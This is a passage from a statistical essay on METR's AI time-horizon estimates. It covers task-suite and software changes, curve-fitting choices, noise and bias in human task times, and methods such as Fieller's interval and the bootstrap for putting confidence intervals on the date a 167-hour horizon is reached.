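METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is weaker support than it sounds. Those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both releases. With that much overlap the estimates should have moved much less than the intervals allow. The later GPT-4 even landed outside its old interval, which had a lower limit of 4.0 minutes. METR's view is that the new tasks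 come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. (The changes also steepen the trend, since older AI models went down and newer ones up.)

METR changed its test software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five AI models on the old tasks in both programs. With the switch to Inspect, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success under Vivaria. The 34% rise for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore compatible with chance variation between runs, although it is equivalent to 56 days of progress. On the new tasks, the three AI models that METR ran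 in both programs had almost the same horizons in each.

The software also determines which tools an AI model can use and how it works through a task. METR tested models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models, and found that they made no significant difference. The April 2026 critique originally claimed that METR was underestimating AI models by not testing them in these products, but its author added a correction after a reader pointed out that METR had done so.

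### The choice of curve

In March 2026, after the correction that cut recent horizons by up to 20%, METR published a note on how much a horizon depends on the curve fitted to the results. Before the correction, the fitting program penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too flat. Such penalties, known as regularization, are a common way to keep a statistical model from fitting noise. A strong AI model succeeds on most of the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near the long end. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the strong model's horizon came out too long. Horizons for weak AI models tended to come out too short, so growth looked slightly faster than it was.

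Failures on very short tasks still flattened the curve after the penalty was removed. This flattening had raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 9 hours to 12. It happens because the fit maximises the probability of the observed results, so each result adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to the loss. A failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success adds as much as ten failures where it predicts 50%. A flatter curve reduces this loss by predicting more failures on easy tasks, and when an AI model's horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite, there are too few long tasks to counteract the flattening.

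METR tried eleven alternative methods of estimating time horizons. One capped the success rate at 99.5% to reduce the effect of occasional careless failures. Others replaced the S-shaped curve with average success rates over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of 2, equivalent to 77 and 131 days of progress respectively. Other AI models were generally less sensitive to the choice of method. Most methods gave recent AI models a shorter 50% horizon than the published one, by up to 35%, which would make the milestone date up to 81 days later. These differences are smaller than the bootstrap intervals, and METR still regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. The intervals also leave out the error from noise in the human task times.

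METR tested which curve predicts best by hiding one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. A single slope for all AI models did best. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, which suggests that most of the differences between fitted slopes are noise. Several other methods, including the published one, predicted almost as well, so the test does not establish which method's horizon is correct.

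An independent reanalysis by Gulyas (2026), *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, ranks the methods differently. Gulyas favours isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer. In his cross-validation, its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for the logistic. Isotonic regression gives GPT-5 a horizon of 1.8 hours, about half of METR's TH1.1 figure. METR also tested isotonic regression but did not list it among the methods that predicted well. The two tests may differ in how they split the data. A curve this flexible benefits if near-copies of the hidden tasks remain in the data used to fit it, and METR hid whole task families to prevent that.

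Isotonic regression also needs a different method for calculating error bars. Halving its error takes eight times as much data, rather than the usual four. The ordinary bootstrap gives invalid intervals for it, so an analyst who switches to isotonic regression but keeps that bootstrap can get a worse interval even if the curve fits better. Gulyas instead uses resamples of size *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *n* is the size of the full sample.

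### Equal ratios of time, unequal steps in difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logistic's straight line with a flexible curve that can only stay level or rise, and that all 26 AI models in their data share. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI models, and close to a straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

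Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions. The simpler one changes only the line. The fuller one also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarity between tasks in the same family and strong agreement between repeated runs. Both versions did better than METR's shared-slope logistic on task families kept out of the fit, under all twelve combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks.

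Much of the improvement comes from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat region may also help explain why the two GPT-4 versions moved so much between suites. If the chance of success hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small change in results moves the 50% point a long way. All three methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AI models, so the correction has little effect on a forecast's starting horizon.

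It has more effect on the forecast's assumptions about longer tasks. The fuller version also estimates each AI model's general ability on the suite, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and visibly better than the fuller version's own horizons do. METR's plot may therefore reflect ability more closely than task length. Ability and task length have stayed close because the relation between human time and difficulty is nearly straight over most of the suite, but a target of 167 hours is about two and a half doublings beyond TH1.1's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relation should stay straight there. AI models that keep improving at the same rate will reach the target sooner than the trend implies if difficulty levels off again between 30 and 167 hours, and later if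 it climbs more steeply.

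## Error in the human task times

METR's confidence intervals treat the human task times as exact, but many of these times are estimates or come from a few attempts. Estimates are most common among the long tasks, which matter most for the horizons of the strongest AI models.

### How a task gets its time

The professionals who attempt METR's tasks have about five years of experience on average and get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, and estimates that an ordinary average would be about 25% longer. With a doubling time of 131 days, raising every horizon by 25% would make the milestone date 42 days earlier.

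METR timed the shortest tasks and some of the longest differently from the rest. Its own staff did the tasks that take seconds, using a web page that stops the clock as soon as they answer, because the usual set-up can add tens of seconds. The RE-Bench research problems are defined as eight-hour tasks. METR told people to work for eight hours and get the best score they could, then set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked seven to nine hours. Any error in these human results therefore affects the pass mark, not the time. Kwa and colleagues warn that the pass mark may be too high because these people could use AI tools.

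If nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded, a METR researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. The researcher may draw on informal test runs or the times for similar tasks. In TH1, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had only an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report 29% for TH1.1.

The share of tasks without measured human times is far higher among long tasks. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1. METR paid people for at most eight hours on a task, so a 20-hour time is unlikely to have come from a normal attempt. The five measured tasks may be the five RE-Bench problems, whose length METR fixed in advance. Cotra cites the shortage of measured times as one reason not to take the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

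### How noisy the times are

METR measured the noise in human task times by comparing different people's successful attempts at the same task. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, meaning the geometric mean that many attempts would give. To measure the error in estimated times, METR used tasks that were estimated first and successfully completed later. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

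Repeated attempts reduce the noise. With four successes, the geometric mean has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length. Errors in estimates also average out across tasks if they are independent. Averaged over the 26 long tasks without measured times, the estimates would then typically be off by a factor of only 1.2. But if the estimators all tend to guess too high on long tasks, averaging won't remove that bias.

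The factor of 4 may also be optimistic, because it comes from tasks that somebody later completed. Many of the tasks that still depend on an estimate are ones that nobody tried or everybody failed, and those are probably harder to judge.

### What each kind of error does to the date

Suppose that METR assigns a task the time *c* · *t*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *t* is its true length. If *b* is 1, every time is wrong by the same factor, *c*. If *b* is greater than 1, the assigned times become more exaggerated as tasks get longer. The same formula applies to the horizons, so

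$$\text{true doubling time} = b \times \text{measured doubling time}$$

The factor *c* does not appear here, because a constant error changes the level of the trend but not its slope.

Suppose one AI model has a measured horizon of 5 minutes and another, released 786 days later, has a measured horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled six times, on average once every 131 days. The table shows how two errors in the human times would change the projected date of a 167-hour horizon, counting from the second model's release.

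| Error in the assigned times | True horizons | True doubling time | Time to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 320 minutes | 131 days | 651 days |
| All twice too long | 2.5 and 160 minutes | 131 days | 782 days |
| Correct at 5 minutes, twice too long at 320 | 5 and 160 minutes | 157 days | 938 days |

The constant error delays the date by one doubling time, or 131 days. The error that grows with length (*b* = 1.2) delays it by 287 days. Both errors are equally large at 320 minutes and lower the starting horizon by the same amount, but the error that grows with length also makes every remaining doubling slower.

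METR's main defence against such an error is the wide range of its task lengths. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that because they span a factor of roughly 10,000, an error related to length would hardly change the doubling time. A twofold error spread across that range, which is 13.3 doublings, would lengthen the doubling time by only 8%. The defence is weaker for a trend fitted only to recent AI models. The same error adds 20% in the example, which covers six doublings, about as many as METR's data since 2023. Kwa also reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most long tasks have no measured times, a systematic error in their estimated times could make the 2025 speed-up in progress look larger or smaller than it was.

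Independent noise in the task times puts some easy tasks among those labelled long and some hard tasks among those labelled short. This flattens the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. For AI models near the top of the suite, the noise also raises the 50% horizon, because the longest assigned times are likely to be overestimates.

Suppose a suite has twenty tasks that truly take 4 hours and five that truly take 16, and the task times are all estimates. If the estimates are as noisy as METR found, about two of the 4-hour tasks will get a time above 16 hours, and so will two or three of the 16-hour tasks. Nearly half of the tasks labelled longer than 16 hours will really be 4-hour tasks, and an AI model that can do 4-hour tasks will seem able to do much longer ones.

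### Adding noise in order to remove it

In simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which METR applied in March 2026, an analyst adds more noise to the task times to see how the results change, because the existing noise cannot be removed directly.

The method needs an estimate of the noise already present. METR assumed that the natural logarithm of an estimated time has a standard deviation of 1.05. For a task with *n* successful attempts it used 0.78/√*n*, and for the tasks that take seconds it assumed no noise. It then multiplied the task times by random factors, so that the added noise had *λ* times the variance of the original noise. For each value of *λ* it made 200 noisy copies of the data and fitted the horizon again in each. Finally, it fitted a curve to the results:

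$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{k\lambda}$$

Here *h*(0) is the published horizon, and *k* is the rate at which added noise inflates it. The total noise variance is (1 + *λ*) times the original, so *λ* = −1 corresponds to no noise. The corrected horizon is therefore *h*(0) · *e*<sup>−*k*</sup>.

For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise variance raised the 50% horizon by about 57% along the fitted curve. Dividing the published 12 hours by 1.57 gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. Across several versions of the analysis, METR puts the reduction at 25% to 40%, which would delay a date extrapolated from Opus 4.6 alone by 54 to 97 days. The horizons of AI models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The noise therefore mainly raises the latest points of the trend, which makes recent growth look faster than it is.

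METR does not trust the exact figure. SIMEX extends a curve to a negative amount of added noise, where there can be no data. The simulations also varied widely, with a 95% range from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon when METR added as much noise as it thought was already there. Reversing that range gives a reduction of 0% to 60%, or a delay of 0 to 173 days. The size and form of the original noise are also uncertain, and the method failed for one flexible curve because some of the noisy fits never fell to 50%.

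The correction did bring different curves closer together. Four of them had given Opus 4.6 horizons of between about 8 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours, and after the correction all four were between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The logistic curve with one slope for all AI models moved least, by 6%. An analyst who cannot run SIMEX can avoid much of this bias by using a shared slope. (The agreement says nothing about whether METR had the right amount of noise, because all four corrections assumed the same amount.)

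METR also ran a cruder check, reducing every task time above eight hours to eight. The 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by 10% to 15%, equivalent to 20 to 31 days of progress. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated task times cannot fully explain the long horizons.

### Failed attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of the task times. Of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, the largest part of the suite, 286 succeeded and met METR's other conditions. Kwa and colleagues discarded the failures because estimating how the chance of success grows with time would take many more attempts per task. They also thought that many people failed for reasons irrelevant to AI models, such as boredom, an interruption, a lack of the right expertise, or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early.

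Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people complete a task in 2 and 3 hours, and two others give up after 4 and 6 hours. The geometric mean of the successes is 2.4 hours. If the two who gave up could have finished with more time, they would have needed more than 4 and 6 hours, so the geometric mean of all four would be more than about 3.5 hours. Survival analysis can use this partial information, since it was first developed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end.

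The bias is probably worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect their times for long tasks to be underestimates, and think they may be underestimating the pace of progress. Independent noise has the opposite effect on the longest times, making them too long.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis carries several of these errors through the whole calculation, from human attempts to doubling times. It accounts for the small number of attempts, failed attempts, and tasks where nobody succeeded and METR had to estimate the time.

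Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Variance scales with the square of the interval width, so the human times, as an independent source of error, add about 30% to the variance that METR already counts.

Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to 47 to 73 days of progress. For Opus 4.6, that would offset much of the SIMEX reduction, so METR's published figure may be closer to the truth than either correction alone suggests. Applying only one correction moves the milestone date in a direction that the other would partly reverse.

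The largest change in the horizons, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, came from assuming that all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. This assumption about how large a shared error could be is not evidence that one exists.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias. METR tries to match people to suitable tasks, so stronger people may have attempted the harder ones. They would finish those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so the times for hard tasks would be too short by comparison. Leaving out failures could have a similar effect, because only the strongest people succeed on a hard task. In the small example above, the people who did the 320-minute tasks might have worked twice as fast as those who did the 5-minute tasks. By a consistent standard, the second AI model's horizon would then be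 640 minutes, the doubling time would be 112 days instead of 131, and the milestone would come about 205 days earlier.

If the people timed on hard tasks were faster in general than those timed on easy tasks, that could undermine the main finding that the doubling time moves by less than 10%. Comparing the same person's times on easy and hard tasks would test this, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to do it.

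### Whose time counts

Even perfectly measured times depend on who does the work. METR says its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, because the people it hires have not worked on the project before. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. But the people METR hires are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the times.

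The 5- to 18-fold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between outside contractors and the maintainers of METR's code comes from four real issues.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

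On issue 8, the contractor's result needed changes before METR could use it. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. Issue 11 only required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the AI models failed it in all 30 runs. METR's horizons therefore seem to apply to the work of someone new to a project.

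The ratios vary a lot, but the extra time is between 64 and 93 minutes in every case, which suggests that getting to know the code and tools takes a fixed amount of time. If so, the extra time would hardly matter for a job that takes a month, and the delay of 300 to 550 days calculated by applying the full ratio to a one-month milestone would be far too long. But a month-long project may require much more background knowledge than a five-minute fix, and four issues are too few to show how the extra time grows with task length.

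A fixed overhead in each task time would also affect the slope, because it lengthens short tasks by a larger factor than long ones. METR's tasks show some sign of this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Without that overhead, the early AI models would have shorter horizons and the trend would be steeper.

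The time labels in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, are guesses at how long an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. METR converted the label "under 15 minutes" into 3.9 minutes, but its contractors took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes on four of those tasks. Two tasks labelled one to four hours took an average of 132 minutes, close to the 120 that METR had assigned.

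The times for the easy tasks were therefore about eight times too short by the contractors' standard, while those for the long tasks were about right. This gives weak AI models horizons that are too short and makes progress look faster. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew by 5.9 doublings on SWE-bench Verified but by only 2.6 on METR's own tasks, and the timing error is large enough to explain most of that difference. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days from their own tasks for AI models released in 2024. With five doublings left to the milestone, those two figures give dates a year apart.

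## Computing an interval for the date from a fitted line

On a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against release date, the milestone date is where the fitted line reaches the target. The number of days until then is the number of doublings still needed divided by the number gained per day. The data determine both numbers only roughly, so the date depends on a ratio of two uncertain quantities.

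Suppose ten doublings remain. At a slope of 0.008 doublings a day they take 1,250 days, at 0.006 they take 1,667, and at 0.004 they take 2,500. The slope falls by the same amount each time, but the second drop adds twice as many days. So even if the estimated slope is equally likely to be too high or too low, the interval for the date extends further on the late side. If the interval for the slope includes zero, the interval for the date has no upper limit.

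### Fitting the line

Let *x* be an AI model's release date in days, *y* the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, and *y*\* the logarithm of the target. With bars for averages, ordinary least squares gives the slope *b* and the crossing date *x*\*:

$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad x^* = \bar{x} + \frac{y^* - \bar{y}}{b}$$

The slope *b* is in doublings per day, so 1/*b* is the doubling time. Measuring from the average point instead of the latest AI model simplifies the algebra, because the errors in the average height and the slope are then uncorrelated.

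The table applies this to five of METR's TH1.1 horizons. The last two columns give the horizon on the fitted line and each AI model's distance from it.

| AI model | Release date | Day | Horizon (minutes) | On the line (minutes) | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | +0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 87 | −0.53 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 110 | +0.14 |
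| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 184 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 303 | +0.08 |

The average point is day 668, at 6.14 doublings above one minute (about 70 minutes). The slope is 0.00662 doublings a day, or one doubling every 151 days. The target of 167 hours is 13.29 doublings above one minute, which is 7.15 doublings above the average point. At this slope, 7.15 doublings take 1,080 days, so the line crosses the target on 26 December 2027.

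The typical distance of the points from the line is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (\text{gap})^2}{n-2}}$$

which is 0.348 doublings here, or a factor of 1.27. The divisor is *n* − 2 because fitting the line has already used up two of the five pieces of information. Writing *S* for the sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average (602,270 here), the standard error of the slope is *s*/√*S*, or 0.00045.

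A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors each way. With five points, *s* is a poor estimate, so the multiplier comes from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and is 3.18. The slope is then between 0.0052 and 0.0080, and the doubling time between 124 and 193 days. The interval for the doubling time is already lopsided, with 27 days below the estimate and 42 above it.

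Most of the information about the slope comes from GPT-4, which is almost two years older than the rest. METR's confidence interval for GPT-4's horizon is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Replacing 3.5 minutes with the low end moves the crossing to August 2027, and using the high end moves it to June 2028. A point so far from the others pulls the line towards itself, so the gap of 0.09 in the table doesn't show that GPT-4's horizon is accurate.

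### The delta method

The delta method treats the ratio as if it were a straight-line function of its two parts near the estimate, which gives a standard error for the date:

$$\text{SE}(x^*) \approx \frac{s}{b}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^* - \bar{x})^2}{S}}$$

The factor *s*/*b* is the scatter converted to days, 52.6 in the example. Under the square root, the first term (0.20) comes from error in the line's height and the second (1.94) from error in its slope. The standard error is 77 days, and error in the slope accounts for nine tenths of the variance. A more distant target would increase only the second term.

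Multiplying by 3.18 gives 245 days each way, or late April 2027 to late August 2028. Using 1.96 instead would give 151 days each way, but with five points that interval would have about 86% coverage rather than the intended 95%.

Simulations in *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) confirmed that the method works well when the slope's standard error is a small fraction of the slope. Here the fraction is 7%. But the method always returns a symmetric interval, so both ends of this one are too early.

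### Fieller's interval

A better method, which the statistician E. C. Fieller published in 1940, tests every possible date separately. For each date *x*, the analyst asks whether the line could plausibly be at the target height on that day, given the errors in its height and slope, and keeps the dates that pass:

$$\left(y^* - \bar{y} - b(x - \bar{x})\right)^2 \le t^2 s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{S}\right)$$

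On a plot, this means drawing the 95% confidence band around the fitted line and finding where a horizontal line at the target enters and leaves the band. The band widens away from the data. Fox (1991), in *Interval Estimation in Calibration Models*, applied Fieller's theorem to calibration, where a laboratory uses a fitted line to estimate an unknown quantity from a measurement. Estimating a milestone date is the same problem, except that the date lies far outside the data.

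Solving for the ends gives

$$x = \bar{x} + \frac{1}{1-g}\left[(x^* - \bar{x}) \pm \frac{ts}{b}\sqrt{\frac{1-g}{n} + \frac{(x^*-\bar{x})^2}{S}}\right], \qquad g = \left(\frac{t \cdot \text{SE}(b)}{b}\right)^2$$

The quantity *g* measures how poorly the data determine the slope. When it is near zero, the formula reduces to the delta method. In the example, *g* is 0.047, which puts the midpoint of the interval 53 days after the estimate.

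| Method | 95% interval | Days before and after 26 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method with 1.96 | late July 2027 to late May 2028 | 151 and 151 |
| Delta method with 3.18 | late April 2027 to late August 2028 | 245 and 245 |
| Fieller | early June 2027 to late October 2028 | 203 and 309 |
| Fieller, plus the scatter of a new AI model | mid-April 2027 to late December 2028 | 256 and 361 |

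The third row is a confidence interval for the day the trend line crosses the target. The fourth is a prediction interval for the release of an AI model that measures 167 hours. Replacing 1/*n* with 1 + 1/*n* in both formulas gives the prediction interval. This adds less than four months to the width, because this far from the data the error in the slope matters more than the scatter of one AI model. The prediction interval still isn't quite right for the *first* AI model to reach the target, because several companies release AI models every few months and the first to reach it will usually lie above the line.

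The same scatter term gives a prediction interval for the next AI model's horizon. For the release date of Claude Opus 4.6, in early February 2026, the line predicts 7.1 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 17.9 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, which falls inside the interval, but this is a weak test because the interval spans more than a factor of six.

### When the interval has no end

Fieller's interval is bounded only if *g* is below 1, that is, if the slope differs significantly from zero. The example almost fails this condition when GPT-4 is removed. The remaining four AI models, all from 2025, give a faster trend, with a doubling time of 120 days and a crossing in June 2027. But they cover only nine months, and with two degrees of freedom the multiplier rises to 4.30. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 66 to 687 days, and the interval for the date runs from July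 2026 to December 2036.

Removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well leaves three points that appear to fit well, all within about 5% of the line. But with one degree of freedom the multiplier is 12.7, and the slope is only 11.2 standard errors from zero, so the interval for the slope includes zero and negative values. Fieller's method therefore keeps every date from late September 2026 onwards. It also keeps every date before about 2007, because a falling line would have passed the target height in the past.

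An unbounded interval reflects a limitation of the data, not a defect in Fieller's method. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method which always gives a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Such methods include the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap. Franz recommends a variant of the bootstrap, also due to Hwang, that resamples the test quantity in Fieller's method instead of the ratio. This variant can return an unbounded interval when the data don't support a finite one, and it doesn't require normally distributed scatter.

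Franz also describes a trap for anyone who publishes a date only when its interval is finite. The 95% refers to all the intervals the method would produce, and the unbounded ones count as successes. If the analyst quietly drops those, the remaining intervals can contain the truth much less often than 95% of the time. A forecaster who tries several sets of AI models and reports the one with a usable interval is doing the same thing. (A prior that excludes flat trends will also make the interval finite, but the late end then depends on the prior.)

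The average of a set of simulated dates is also a poor summary. If the slope has a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean or variance, because slopes very close to zero produce dates so remote that the average doesn't converge as more dates are simulated, whereas the median does.

### METR's bootstrap

Least squares treats each horizon as a single number and estimates error only from the scatter around the line. METR's bootstrap starts from the test results instead. Kwa and colleagues resampled at three levels, 10,000 times. With METR's details for TH1.1, which has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, one round goes as follows.

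1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real suite. Some families come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw from each AI model's runs, of which there are typically eight.
4. Recompute the task weights (one divided by the square root of the family's size) and refit the logistic curve for every AI model, which gives a new set of horizons.
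5. Fit a new line to the new horizons and record its doubling time and the date on which it crosses the target.

After all the rounds, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded dates are the ends of the 95% interval. Each round produces its own crossing date, so no formula for a ratio is needed, and the interval can be lopsided without any adjustment.

On TH1, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days with an interval of 166 to 240. The interval extends further on the fast side (41 days) than on the slow side (33 days), the opposite of the five-point interval. This is probably because a draw that leaves out the tasks the strongest AI models fail can raise their horizons a long way, which steepens the line, while other draws don't lower them as far. The slope in this fit is so far from zero that the theorem on finite intervals has little practical effect.

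The bootstrap and the least-squares interval answer different questions. The rounds above change the tasks and keep the AI models fixed, so the spread reflects how much the trend would differ on another suite of similar tasks. It doesn't reflect how much the trend would differ if companies had happened to release other AI models. The least-squares interval covers the second kind of variation, and the first only as far as it shows up as scatter around the line. Kwa and colleagues examined the two separately, with one bootstrap over tasks, one over runs and one over AI models. (Their interval for the one-month date also allows for other sources of error.)

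### Errors that AI models share

A single horizon is uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction, but the doubling time is uncertain by only about 19%. An unusually easy or hard suite shifts every AI model's horizon in the same direction, and an error shared by all the horizons does not change the slope. If every horizon in the five-point example is 1.5 times too long, the doubling time stays the same and the crossing date moves 88 days later, to late March 2028.

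Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on individual tasks have an average correlation of about 0.7 between pairs of AI models. Much of that correlation arises because long tasks are hard for all of them. After they adjusted for task length and each AI model's ability, the correlation was 0.38.

That figure allows a rough check on the five-point example. METR's intervals for the five horizons correspond to standard errors of about 0.48 doublings. If the correlation of 0.38 between tasks also holds between horizons, the shared part of the error is 0.30 doublings and the separate part is 0.38 doublings. The points should then scatter around the line by at least 0.38 doublings. Their actual scatter is 0.35, about as close as five points could be expected to come. If all the error were separate, the expected scatter would be at least 0.48. Five points can't rule out that possibility, but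 they fit partly shared error better.

The Fieller interval leaves out shared error because it estimates error from the scatter around the line, and a shared error produces no scatter. At the five-point doubling time, a shared error of 0.30 doublings equals 45 days. Combining this with the earlier standard error of 77 days gives a standard error of 89 days, about a sixth larger.

A bootstrap includes the shared error if every AI model gets the same draw of tasks in each round. METR currently runs the bootstrap separately for each model, which is fine for single horizons but would distort an interval for the trend, because separate draws treat the models' errors as unrelated. With a correlation of 0.38 between those errors, the interval for the slope would be about a quarter too wide, and the allowance for a shared error that moves the whole line up or down would be too small. It is worth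 checking whether METR's code draws tasks separately for each model before reusing it for a milestone date.

The cancellation is also only partial. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says error bars for comparisons between AI models are "a bit smaller" than for single horizons. GPT-4's horizon depends on tasks that take people a few minutes, and Opus 4.5's on tasks that take hours, so a batch of unusually easy long tasks would lengthen Opus 4.5's horizon and barely change GPT-4's. If the four horizons from 2025 are 1.5 times too long and GPT-4's is correct, the true doubling time is 167 days and the crossing moves 196 days later, to July 2028. This delay is more than twice what the same error in all five horizons would cause.

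### Too few AI models

A trend in frontier models rarely has more than a dozen points, and all the methods above become unreliable with so few. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on seven frontier models.

Resampling the AI models doesn't solve the problem. If an analyst draws five from the five in the example, with replacement, GPT-4 is missing from a third of the draws, and the line then depends on nine months of data. A draw containing only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 gives a doubling time of 50 days, and one containing only GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 gives 188 days, the longest any draw can give. No draw can give a flat or falling line, because each of the five AI models has a longer horizon than the one before. The bootstrap will therefore always give a finite date here, however weakly the data constrain the slope.

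The other common version keeps the release dates and resamples the gaps from the line. It has the opposite fault, giving intervals that are too narrow. It divides by 5 instead of 3 when estimating the scatter, and its percentiles don't account for how poorly five points determine that scatter. For the slope in the example, its interval would be roughly half as wide as the one from Student's *t*. For five to ten AI models, Fieller's formula with the correct multiplier is easier and safer.

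Even the correct multiplier can't prevent the interval from depending on which points happen to be in the data. The true scatter could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate of 0.348. METR's suite also includes a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes, when the five-point line was already at almost 10. Adding it nearly doubles the estimated scatter, to 0.66 doublings. The crossing moves from December to October 2027, and the 95% interval grows to two years, from January 2027 to January 2029. More data made the interval wider, because the original five points had been unusually well behaved. (Refitting on other sets of AI models and years is a test in its own right.)

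The formulas also treat each AI model as independent evidence. But models from the same company, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, share methods, data and staff. If one lies above the trend, its successor is likely to as well. If neighbouring points in a long series have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of the slope is about 1.7 times the figure the formulas give. In a short series the correlation is almost impossible to estimate, so an analyst can only report how the interval would change under a few assumed values.

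Fitting the line only to frontier models adds another kind of dependence. A model is included because it was among the best when it came out, so a disappointing release never appears as a point below the line. The points therefore scatter less around the line than AI models in general would.

### A line that has to stay straight

Every interval in this section assumes that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line through the data and on to the target. The confidence band widens only because a small error in estimating a constant slope has a larger effect at later dates, and it does not account for changes in the slope.

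The data already give some reason to doubt a constant slope. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the 2019–2025 trend by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). In the six-point fit, the first GPT-4 is above the line, the next two AI models are below it and the last three are above it, as would be expected if growth were accelerating. Six points are too few to establish that the trend curves, and the statistical models that Moss compared in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fit all of TH1.1 about equally well but give very different forecasts.

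Errors in the human task times are missing as well, though ErnestScribbler found that they have little effect on the doubling time.

The five-point line can now be checked against a result from a year later. It predicted a horizon of about 26.5 hours for 20 November 2026, the day Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The two figures come from different task suites, so some of the agreement may be luck. Their doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is below the five-point interval of 124 to 193 days. The remaining 2.6 doublings take about 13 months at the line's pace and 9.5 months at theirs, so the predicted date can still be wrong by months even though the line nearly matched the reported level in 2026.

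## Choosing the AI models and years that enter the fit

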